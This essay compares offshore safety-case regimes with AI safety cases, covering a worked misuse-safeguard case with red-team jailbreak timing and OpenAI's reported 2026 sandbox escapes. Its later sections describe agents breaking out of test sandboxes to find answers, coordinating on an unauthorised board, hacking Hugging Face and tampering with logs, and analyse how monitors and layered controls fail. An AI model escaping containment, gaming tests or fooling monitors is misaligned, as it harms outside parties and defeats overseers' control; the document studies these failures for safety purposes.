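Key Programme 3, which ran from 2004 to 2007, was HSE's largest check of whether the paperwork matched the equipment. It followed years of cost-cutting and two deaths in 2002 caused directly by failures of equipment integrity. As head of HSE's Offshore Division, Powell (2008) reported the findings in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity*. Inspectors covered nearly 100 installations from 33 companies, or 40% of the platforms on the British continental shelf, according to Offshore Technology.

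According to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*, teams of three, usually two specialists and a regulatory inspector, gave each topic a colour. Green meant the team found no degradation, amber meant HSE would write to the company, and red meant HSE was considering enforcement. A committee later settled on one colour per topic for each platform. Inspectors also rated tests of individual elements, such as shutdown valves.

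SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) reported that the physical state of the plant was "poor" at more than half of the sites. Powell thought that companies controlled the main structures and the main equipment containing oil and gas reasonably well, but that valves and other ancillary parts were in decline. A poor rating does not measure the probability that a deluge system or valve would have failed in an emergency.

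The findings on performance standards are more useful for judging the regime. Many standards were too generic to measure performance against, and some companies used the same one on all their installations even though the systems differed. Criteria for passing a test were often missing. Managers onshore therefore could not tell whether their critical elements met the standard, even if technicians did every test on time. Powell gave a valve's maximum closing time as an example of a checkable criterion. He also found too little end-to-end testing of systems. The earlier example of a trip showed that the reliability figure means little below the level of the whole system.

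Powell reported that companies poorly understood how deterioration in equipment not listed as safety-critical could affect their control of a major accident. Designating equipment by its purpose doesn't solve that problem, because somebody still has to work out what a failure could lead to.

The ten mobile drilling units in the sample did better than the other installations on nearly everything except the maintenance of critical elements, where they were only comparable. Their deluge systems and the doors and ventilation of their refuges caused particular concern, and Powell pointed out that these had all been key issues at Piper Alpha. He suggested several reasons for the units' better overall condition, including that customers audit a drilling unit before and during hire, and that its owner earns money by having it ready to work. Both give the owner a commercial reason to keep equipment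 in order, which the operator of a producing platform may not have.

Powell argued that managers are under constant pressure to reduce costs because analysts publish cost comparisons every year and nobody does the same for risk. He wanted companies to track overdue repairs and how long they operate with degraded safety-critical equipment.

### Counting overdue work

SHP reports that by 2009 the industry had made good progress on the problems identified by Key Programme 3. But the backlog grew again when the pandemic cut the number of people who could work offshore. In the letters that Energy Voice obtained, the largest safety-critical backlog was on EnQuest's Magnus platform, at 17,800 hours in December 2022, or about a year's work for ten people. It had grown by around 8% since the start of the year, while the platform's backlog of ordinary maintenance had fallen by 41%. Safety-critical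 work should normally come first, but some repairs need specialists or a shutdown, which may explain the difference. EnQuest declined to comment.

Offshore Energies UK (OEUK), the trade body, replied that the industry's backlog had stopped growing and had fallen by about 4% in 2022. Companies had also moved 40% of overdue work into a "deferred" category, meaning specialists had reviewed it and assessed the risk. This is better than leaving the work unexamined, but it still has to be done. In 2024, Energy Voice reported that Samantha Peace, HSE's energy director, found some companies had gone "backwards". She also found a lack of clear methods for managing the risk of deferred critical work, such as using equally effective substitutes.

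More recent evidence is mixed. OEUK's *Health & Safety Insight 2025* records a further fall in backlog hours in 2024 and a fifth year in a row without a major release of oil or gas. The minutes of a November 2025 meeting (Wilson, 2025, *Offshore Major Accident Hazard Advisory Committee*) note another reduction in the backlog over the summer. They also record HSE's concern about fire-fighting systems, over which it had already taken enforcement action. HSE planned to send every operator a questionnaire and to choose installations for inspection in 2026.

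Hours of overdue work are easy to count but a poor measure of risk. About 10,000 of the overdue hours on Magnus were for explosion-protected electrical equipment, and clearing one set of blocked nozzles might reduce risk more than hundreds of those hours of work. The legal definition would still determine what goes on the list, but an importance measure such as the zero-credit test, applied to groups of degraded elements together, could help to decide what to repair first.

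### Paper safety

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, made the best-known attack on safety cases after an accident involving the Royal Air Force patrol aircraft Nimrod XV230. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 when leaking fuel touched an exposed hot pipe (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). All 14 people on board died. The burning compartment had no fire protection system and the crew could not reach it, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

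The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft took nearly four years to produce and cost over £400,000. Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that "missed the key dangers". He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe a system is safe are likely to treat an unresolved hazard as unfinished paperwork.

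BAE Systems, which prepared the Nimrod's safety case, left many hazards marked "Open" and "Unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the finding that BAE deliberately did not disclose the scale of the unresolved hazards to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, attended the same handover meetings and also got the impression that BAE had finished the job. The Nimrod's hazard log, independent adviser and sign-off did not prevent the accident.

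Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases" and making them succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a response from the consultancy Risktec, accepts that a safety case is worthless unless safety is part of engineering and operations, but points out that the military had introduced its regime only in 2002, while other industries had longer experience. This defence is weak because British offshore operators had been writing safety cases for over a decade when Key Programme 3 found performance standards that nobody could measure and a workforce that did not understand how the safety case related to the equipment.

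The government responded by giving the checking to an independent regulator for military air safety, which it set up in April 2010, according to the MAA External Audit Panel. This is a better answer, provided the regulator inspects equipment as well as documents. The letter about Dunbar shows the value of doing both. HSE could object because the platform's records contained a failed test and no retest.

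Potter and Holroyd call their method for such checks "line of sight". A team of HSE specialists reads the safety case and the verification scheme and picks two or three severe accident scenarios specific to the installation, preferably ones where the reasoning seems weak. Inspectors then follow each scenario from its cause, through the equipment and its performance standard, to the operator's tests and the verifier's work. They also ask open questions to see whether staff understand what the equipment is for.

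Potter and Holroyd concede that verifiers do not always have an up-to-date view of this whole chain. A verifier without that view can confirm that everything on the list works but cannot judge whether the list is complete. They give the example of Interocean 2, a mobile rig that sank under tow at around the time of Piper Alpha. The towline parted, cargo shifted on deck and sheared off the vents to a very large central space, and heavy seas were washing over the deck. The rig's stability assessment had instead used generic damage from a collision with a ship. Potter and Holroyd report that their inspections have consistently improved understanding and reduced risk, though they give no figures.

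## A model safety case for safeguards against AI misuse

An HSE inspector can follow an offshore safety case from a gas fire down to the test of one set of nozzles. The nearest public equivalent for an AI company's filters is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked example about a hypothetical developer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, wrote it with MIT and two AI safety organisations, Redwood Research and MATS.

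AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the blog post that introduced the example, explains that testers could already report how hard a safeguard was to beat, but it was unclear how a developer should use such a result to decide whether to release a model. The example is meant to link the result to the decision through an estimate of risk.

The imaginary developer offers an AI assistant that could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. It trains the assistant to refuse such requests, monitors conversations, bans accounts that misuse the service, and updates the system every 24 hours to block any jailbreaks it has found.

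### From the top claim down

Safety cases often separate claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false. Evidence is a test result, a document or an expert's judgement. An argument is the reason why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim. The example sets out its claims and evidence as a nested list, and mostly lets the nesting stand for the arguments. The top of the list looks like this:

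| Claim | Support offered in the example |
|---|---|
| The assistant does not raise risk above a set threshold | The three claims below |
| Only one route to harm could raise it that far | Experts' reading of tests of the model's capabilities |
| Risk by that route stays below the threshold if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures | Red-team results, a risk model, and a promise to correct problems within a month |
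| The safeguards will stay in place | The developer's procedures; no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them |

Most of the detail is under the third row. The developer has to show that its tests are either accurate or overstate the real risk. The red team must therefore be more skilled than the novices it stands in for, and at least as well funded and motivated. Its test requests must resemble the ones a real attacker would make, and the safeguards it faces must be no stronger than the deployed ones. The evidence at the bottom of the list is quite concrete and includes details such as how the developer hires and pays the red team.

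The assistant must also behave in tests as it does in deployment, since a model that pretended to be safer during tests would make every measurement unreliable. The example relies on the claim that language models do not appear able to keep up such a pretence through safety testing. A developer using it therefore still needs inability arguments. AISI notes elsewhere that an argument from misuse safeguards still has to show that the system is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. A developer who copied the example for a model released in late 2026 would need new evidence on this point.

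The other two supporting claims get much less attention and look weaker. The claim in the second row depends on a thorough search for routes to harm, but Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The evidence in the last row mainly rules out sabotage by outsiders. Anthropic itself switched off its filters on the human-feedback platforms by misplacing a setting, and a safety case with this evidence could have passed review while the filters were off.

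### What the red team measures

The example's red team consists of paid contractors and members of the public in a bug bounty programme. Each person gets a set of harmful requests, or safer substitutes if the real ones would be dangerous to share. They may reword requests, split them up, or work through them in any order. They submit whatever they extract to a grader, at most once every five minutes, and move on when the score is high enough. Contractors earn a bonus for making the measured risk as high as possible, and the developer drops those who do much worse than their colleagues. None of them should own shares in the company.

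The result is a curve that plots the time it takes to get past the safeguards against the number of requests fulfilled. Unlike the failure rate of 1 in 100 in the invented company's spreadsheet, the curve measures how much the safeguards slow attackers down, which suits a filter that almost anybody could beat eventually.

Even this measurement depends on a judgement about attackers. The real service blocks known jailbreaks once a day. In the test, the developer also blocks them after every third fulfilled request, because experts think a novice couldn't use more than three answers a day. More frequent blocking makes the red team's job harder, so if real novices could use ten answers a day, the test would overstate how much the safeguards slow them down.

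### From time to risk

The developer then puts the curve into what the example calls an uplift model. Uplift here is the expected harm that the assistant adds to what would happen without it. The model has seven inputs. The values in the last column are invented for illustration:

| Input | Meaning | Source | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Attempts by novices per year | Experts on the threat | 6 |
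| $f_T(t)$ | How long novices keep trying | Experts on the threat | Four stop after 6 months, two after 12 |
| $D$ | Expected damage from one success | Experts on the threat | 10,000 deaths |
| $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ | Chance of success after time $t$ with no assistant | Experts on the threat | 0.033% after 12 months |
| $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ | The same with an unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests | 1.2% after 12 months |
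| $Q$ | Requests a novice gets through per day with an unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests | 2 |
| $E(r)$ | Extra time needed to get $r$ requests past the safeguards | Red team | 1 day per request |

The expected harm per year is the number of attempts, times the damage from a success, times the average chance of success:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

The integral averages the chance of success over novices who persist for different lengths of time. With only two groups of novices, it becomes a sum. Suppose also that doubling the time quadruples the chance of success, so that an unprotected assistant gives a novice who stops after six months a 0.3% chance and one who stops after a year a 1.2% chance. The six attempts then produce $4 \times 0.003 + 2 \times 0.012 = 0.036$ expected successes per year, or 360 expected deaths, though most years would have none.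 Without any assistant, each chance is a thirty-sixth as large, so the existing risk is 10 expected deaths per year. The unprotected assistant adds 350.

Safeguards come in through a shift of the success curve:

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}\big(r/Q\big)$$

With an unprotected assistant, a novice makes $r$ requests in $r/Q$ days. With safeguards, the same progress takes a further $E(r)$ days. In the illustration, a novice makes two requests a day without safeguards, and safeguards add a day to each request, so one day's progress takes three days. A year-long attempt gets only as far as four months would without safeguards, and a six-month attempt gets only as far as two months would. All the chances of success fall to a ninth of what they were, and the expected deaths fall from 360 to 40.

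The uplift is what remains after subtracting the existing risk:

$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}} = 40 - 10 = 30$$

If the developer's threshold is 50 expected deaths a year, it can release the assistant.

### Halving the measured time

Suppose real attackers need only half a day per request. One day's progress then takes two days instead of three, and the chances of success are a quarter of what they would be without safeguards, instead of a ninth.

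| | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Safeguards as measured | Evasion time halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days needed for one day's progress | – | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of success in 6 months | 0.008% | 0.3% | 0.033% | 0.075% |
| Chance of success in 12 months | 0.033% | 1.2% | 0.13% | 0.3% |
| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 360 | 40 | 90 |
| Uplift | 0 | 350 | 30 | 80 |

Halving one input has multiplied the uplift by 2.7 and taken it over the threshold. For a decision, it helps to know how far the input can move before the answer changes. The uplift reaches the threshold of 50 when the evasion time falls to about 0.72 days per request. If the red team's figure is more than about 38% too high, the developer will release an assistant that it should have held back. A developer should publish this break-even time next to the measured one, so that reviewers can see how accurate the test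 has to be.

The column for the unprotected assistant gives the zero-credit result. Without its safeguards, the assistant exceeds the threshold by a factor of seven. Removing the safeguards multiplies the uplift by about 12, which is their risk achievement worth.

The choice of success curve matters at least as much as the red team's figure, although no red team measures it. The next table keeps the totals for no assistant and an unprotected assistant at 10 and 360, and changes only how the chance of success grows with time:

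| Chance of success grows with | Uplift, safeguards as measured | Uplift, evasion time halved |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 110 | 170 |
| The square of time | 30 | 80 |
| The cube of time | 3 | 35 |

If success grows in proportion to time, the assistant fails even with the safeguards as measured. If success grows with the cube of time, the assistant passes in both cases, though the uplift rises tenfold between them. Two experts who agree about the attackers, the damage and the red-team results could still reach opposite decisions if they drew this curve differently.

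The formula also gives a negative illustrative uplift when each request takes more than two and a half days, which would mean that the assistant reduces risk by slowing attackers down. This happens because the model assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order however long they take. A real novice would presumably carry on without the assistant, so it makes more sense to set the minimum uplift at zero.

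### The attackers in the model

The red team can be better than the average novice and still give a misleading result. Suppose each person who tries has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a given month. A red team of 50 would have about a 5% chance of finding one. If 100,000 users tried, about 100 would succeed, and if one of them shared the method, others could use it without finding their own. To account for this, the red team in the example can search the internet for jailbreaks, and buy them, for as long as the model is in service. The developer therefore keeps testing after release and uses the results to update its estimate.

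The number of attackers and their persistence are harder to test. The uplift doubles to 60, which is over the threshold, if there are 12 attempts instead of 6, or if there are still 6 but all of them continue for a year. The example treats the number of attempts as fixed, even after a jailbreak is published. That seems optimistic, because news that a safeguard has failed could well attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

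The developer's response time limits the damage from a shared jailbreak. In one simulation, the example's safeguards suddenly stop working altogether. Risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to exploit the failure. The developer has promised to correct problems within one month, by improving the safeguards or restricting access, so it appears to have time to spare.

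The margin is smaller with the illustrative figures above. If every attempt included one month without working safeguards, a six-month attempt would make two and two-thirds months' progress instead of two, and the uplift would rise from 30 to 50, which is exactly the threshold. The month also starts only when the developer identifies the problem, and an attacker who keeps a jailbreak private may delay that for a long time. According to the example, one month is an arbitrary choice and would be too slow for any harm that an attacker could cause within days. The example leaves such threats as an open problem.

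Because testing everything at once is often impractical, AISI describes testing some components separately and combining the results, but this can miss safeguards that fail together. Suppose half of the extra day per request is spent getting past the filter and half replacing banned accounts. A new method that halves only the first part leaves three quarters of a day, and the uplift is about 48, just inside the threshold. But if the monitoring also fails to detect the new method, the developer has no reason to ban anyone, so the extra time falls to a quarter of a day and the uplift rises to 150. Separate tests of the filter and the bans would miss this unless someone asked whether the bans depend on the same monitoring.

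### The Institute's general principles

AISI had already published a more general procedure, which a developer can follow without a risk model. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and on what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards in the planned system.
3. Gather evidence that they work, and have third parties collect or assess some of it.
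4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough.

The list in the second step resembles an offshore register of critical elements. It distinguishes safeguards that stop users from getting harmful output, safeguards that keep attackers off the system, and safeguards that maintain the other two. The last group includes daily updates against new jailbreaks, which a developer might easily leave off a list of filters. The procedure does not cover protection against theft of the model.

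The procedure is less helpful for deciding how good a safeguard must be. AISI's sample requirement is that the safeguards stop users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model's help. If this means every user and every attack, no filter could meet it, so a developer who adopts it will have to accept a weaker standard and explain why. The offshore performance standards that Powell criticised in Key Programme 3 were also too general to measure anything against. In the example safety case, the risk threshold and the evasion curve provide the numbers that the sample requirement lacks, and the document as a whole carries out the fifth step.

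### Working backwards from the harm

A developer can also start from an acceptable level of harm and calculate how well the safeguards must work, as process engineers do when they set an integrity level. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) does this for cyberattacks, where an attacker may need few requests and the example's time-based model would fit poorly.

For each type of attack, the risk calculation multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm from each success. It then subtracts the harm that would happen without AI and adds up the results. Finally, it multiplies the AI-assisted harm by an exposure factor, set at 1 for a model that anybody can use through the developer's servers. Safeguards lower the factor, and releasing the weights can push it above 1.

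For a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 out of 10 tries, public access would add an estimated $67.9 billion of harm a year. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep that harm below $1 billion, and to 0.74% to keep it below $500 million. These targets require reducing risk by factors of 68 and 136, which correspond to safety integrity levels 1 and 2 on the scale used for process plants.

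The total harm is proportional to exposure, a simpler relationship than the one between safeguards and uplift in the example. A coverage gap of 1.5% would therefore use up the whole $1 billion allowance, much as the 1% gap did for the invented company.

Anterola and colleagues call these percentages targets for auditors and do not claim that any existing safeguard meets them. To check whether one does, an auditor would need to know how often identity checks accept the wrong people, how often attackers get past monitoring, and how well accounts and weights are protected. The paper's exposure factors are the researchers' own guesses. All the dollar figures also scale with an estimate of current cybercrime losses, $500 billion a year, which has a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that interval, the exposure permitted under the $1 billion target falls from about 7% to 0.7%,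 a difference of one integrity level.

Their firmest conclusion is that the yearly harm from unrestricted public access exceeds $1 billion at every point in the interval. Whether access restricted to vetted customers would be acceptable depends on the assumptions. The $1 billion benchmark comes from a Californian law that applies it to a single incident, but they compare it with a yearly total made up largely of small frauds and break-ins. They acknowledge this mismatch and treat the benchmark as a rough guide to scale.

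### How much of this anyone has checked

A red team can directly measure only one input to the uplift model, the evasion time, and the example uses a hypothetical value for it. About a third of the pieces of evidence in the nested list are just expert assessment. The example describes the model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but argues that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. The model is at least easy to challenge, because anyone can change its inputs in an interactive version.

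Experts can supply the missing numbers. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters for figures close to the ones the model needs. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

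Nobody can check those percentages against a record of such epidemics, but researchers have checked some related predictions. Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much access to language models improved people's laboratory skills, and forecasters predicted the result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction, came closer to the actual result than specialists in biosecurity or virology. This is one trial with models from mid-2025, but it is a reason to have good forecasters as well as subject experts supply the inputs of a safety case.

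The same forecasters thought the likelihood of an outbreak would only double if a later trial found a fivefold improvement from language models. Such trials could base the unprotected success curve partly on measurement, but someone would still have to judge how success in a laboratory exercise translates into harm.

Cyber risk models also have few tested inputs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses language models to help estimate the values in its risk model, and compares their estimates with those of human experts. Anterola and colleagues, who drew on that work, note that human experts had validated the estimated effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios they considered.

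The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore how to estimate residual risk from safeguard tests. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes Joshua Clymer, the example's lead author, as expecting most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking among researchers. But it also warns that people whose task is to argue for safety may reason towards the answer they want. The uplift model makes this easy, because a developer who dislikes the result can change the success curve without changing the red team's figures.

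## OpenAI's containment and monitoring after the Hugging Face incident

The imaginary developer's safeguards apply to customers' use of a model. OpenAI also has to protect outsiders from models that no customer has used yet, because it tests how well they can break into computer systems. It switches off its cybersecurity filters for these tests, since the filters would make a model look less capable than it is. Instead, it runs the models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers.

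The isolation failed in July 2026, during a test called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents (models working through tasks by themselves) got out of their sandboxes and reached the internet, looking for the answers to the test. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026), which investigated at OpenAI's request, found that the agents had coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on July 20.

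### What the tests relied on

OpenAI had relied almost entirely on the sandbox, which it says it had "tested and validated". According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI had other safeguards that were not running. It already had monitors, which are AI systems that read another model's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). They covered many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding, but not these tests. The gap resembled the one on Anthropic's feedback platforms, except that OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards on purpose.

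OpenAI later estimated that the standing instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT, which were missing from the test, could have reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Even that might not have been enough. If half of the 1,200 agents would otherwise have joined in, a hundredfold reduction would still leave six, and a single agent that got out could tell the others how to do the same.

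The 1,200 sandboxes also shared an internal service, so they were not independent barriers. Once one agent had found a weakness in that service, the others could use it too, much as attackers can share a jailbreak.

The agents had a strong incentive to keep attacking the sandbox. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents stuck on possibly impossible tasks attacked the sandbox for days at a time, whereas the process industry's table of integrity levels was meant for automatic safety shutdowns that a plant needs about once a year.

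If the sandbox failed, OpenAI still had a general cybersecurity alarm and staff to respond to it. This backup had a poor record before July 8. In late May, a team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules, but the leaders who handled the later incident did not grasp what this meant. When the alarm went off on June 27, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded the shared service, responders found that the agents had also taken control of it. The staff fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed testing on July 7, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

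Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded to some of them earlier. Similarly, staff at Buncefield freed a sticking gauge and carried on filling the tank.

### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI first responded by slowing development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July incident, use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. According to Help Net Security's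 *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. This is a substantial increase, and it gives OpenAI a continuing incentive to narrow the coverage again.

Containment failed a second time on September 20. A research model in training exploited a network configuration error and gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

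During that halt, OpenAI published guidelines for the documents that should accompany a training run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

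The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Several of the details The Indian Express lists address what went wrong in July:

- Developers should attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model, and also attack every service that the model could touch.
- They should keep records of agents' activity in a form that nobody can alter.
- They should track how often models recognise that they are in a test, and set levels at which a run may not proceed.
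- An urgent alert should reach someone on call and be able to pause the run automatically.

*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) describes guidelines under which several senior managers should review each safety case, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each should be able to veto the run, which is a stronger power than that of an offshore verifier, who can only record a reservation. But these reviewers all work for OpenAI, and some of them run the research that a veto would delay. The guidelines also make the managers in charge of a run answerable for its safety case in their performance reviews, which is meant to offset this conflict of interest.

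In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, TheZvi thought the measures would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them, but did not know whether they would be enough. OpenAI has implemented at least some of them. By November, it required an approved safety case before any research job in which a model acts as an agent could run. Software can enforce this requirement but can't assess the quality of the safety case.

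### Four layers and what they share

The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, extends the account to models that staff or customers use. It describes four layers of protection: the model's own alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and monitoring. OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages:

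| Stage | What the model can reach | Layers that carry most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A sandbox with no live internet | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | More of the internet, staff messages, code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level protections and monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever users connect it to | Alignment and system-level controls |

A model loses much of its sandbox when staff start using it, so safety then depends more on the model's alignment. The evidence for alignment must therefore be ready before staff get access, although it comes largely from tests in which the model may recognise that it is being watched. OpenAI requires a safety review between stages, which is credible only if it sometimes stops a model from advancing. The one public example came in September, when OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal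 tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised.

OpenAI claims that the layers "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". Under the zero-credit test, this means that the estimated risk should still be acceptable with any one layer removed. OpenAI says it evaluates a different condition at each stage, whether the combined protections are sufficient. The invented AI company met that condition with a filter and reviewers, even though its service was unacceptable without the filter.

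For the claim to hold, OpenAI would also have to show that one cause is unlikely to defeat several layers at once. Monitoring may fail much more often when the sandbox has already failed than it ordinarily does, so the relevant figure is its failure rate in those cases.

Alignment and monitoring will probably fail together in some cases, because OpenAI's monitors work best when a model writes down what it intends to do. Training could produce a model that misbehaves and leaves its intentions out of its reasoning. One of the September guidelines guards against this by hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, so that the model does not learn to write reasoning that scores well.

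An escaped agent might also interfere with the monitor. In July, agents tried to tamper with their records to fool the test's scorer. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, but agents later gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

A third possible common cause is that OpenAI uses its own models both as monitors and as attackers in its security exercises. If the whole family of models tends to overlook a kind of attack, the exercises could leave the sandbox open to it and the monitor could miss it.

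Those exercises, in which teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously try to break out of the research environment, could supply the missing figure. If the ordinary monitors run at the same time, the share of successful escapes that raise no alert directly measures the overlap, at least for attackers like these models.

In July, the agents got past one control after another over several days and left notes for each other. They did not need to get past every control simultaneously, as OpenAI argues in its technical report that agents facing several independent controls must. Layered controls protect against such an attack only if somebody notices that one has failed and acts before the next one fails.

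### How fast the monitors react

In October OpenAI described how its expanded monitoring works. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, simple classifiers first check a model's internal activity for warning signs. An AI reviewer then checks what the agent has written and done, and an AI investigator examines anything the reviewer flags. Severe cases go to people. The largest reinforcement learning runs skip the classifiers and start with the AI reviewer.

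For other activity, the reviewer also gets a random 5% of what the classifiers do not flag. If the classifiers miss 20 separate pieces of one agent's misconduct, this sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one. If they miss a single harmful act, the chance of including it is 5%.

The public evidence on speed comes from the July records and the September escape:

| Step | July, as it happened | Replay of the July records | September, live | OpenAI's aim or limit |
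|---|---|---|---|---|
| From internet access to alert | About 11 days | About 30 minutes | Within 15 minutes | 30 minutes from when a concern surfaces |
| From alert to human response | Same day | Outside the test | Review began after 3 minutes | Pause unless clearly a false alarm within 30 minutes |
| From stop instruction to last output | Not stated | Outside the test | Not stated | 35 seconds |

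For the replay, OpenAI ran the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert at a point in the recording more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face. If staff had then used their full 30 minutes and stopped the agents in 35 seconds, the agents would have been loose for about an hour. That leaves a wide margin at the speed of the July attack, though a faster model would reduce it.

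The replay shows that the records contained warning signs that the monitors could recognise. A failure would have been very bad news. But OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, at least for its own review of the records. To the extent that the system in the replay had the same improvements, its success is weaker evidence that it would catch an unfamiliar attack. The replay also provides no false-alarm rate, because OpenAI knew that these records contained an attack.

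The replay's larger limitation is that it stopped at the alert and did not test how people would respond. OpenAI's responders had an alert on June 27, but they found an innocent-looking explanation for it because the test asked the agents to break into things. Under the new rule, responders would have to pause the activity unless they could conclusively dismiss the alert, but a responder who thinks an attack is part of the test could still dismiss it. OpenAI could check for this by staging unannounced escapes during real cybersecurity tests and seeing what the people on call decide.

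The September event is better evidence in some ways. The monitors were working live, nobody knew in advance that the model would escape, and a person looked at the alert. Still, a monitor that catches only one escape in five would have a 20% chance of catching the first one. Escapes that the monitors miss may also never be counted. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the July attack. The September alert was quick but came after the model had got out, so the event shows that monitoring can shorten an escape but not that it can prevent one.

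OpenAI announced the last part of the chain, a system called Control Room, in November. Each research job needs permission from Control Room to get output from a model. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the control in the software that runs the models because researchers' own code changes too often to hold a critical protection. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking every request.

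Control Room blocks all requests if it breaks down. In November this applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company also keeps checking whether any models are running outside the system, a test of coverage that Anthropic lacked on its feedback platforms.

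A maximum stopping time is the kind of checkable standard that Powell found missing on many offshore platforms. But it covers only the last step of a shutdown, like the closing time of a valve in a trip system, which also needs a sensor and a decision. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the clock starts only when Control Room receives the instruction, and that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on false alarms or how often it has used the system. After a stop, a job may also keep running without the model, as presumably would any program that an agent had already started on somebody else's computer.

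### What outsiders will examine

Two METR staff and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's August investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. They concentrated on the agents' behaviour during that week, so their work does little to explain why staff let the June run continue.

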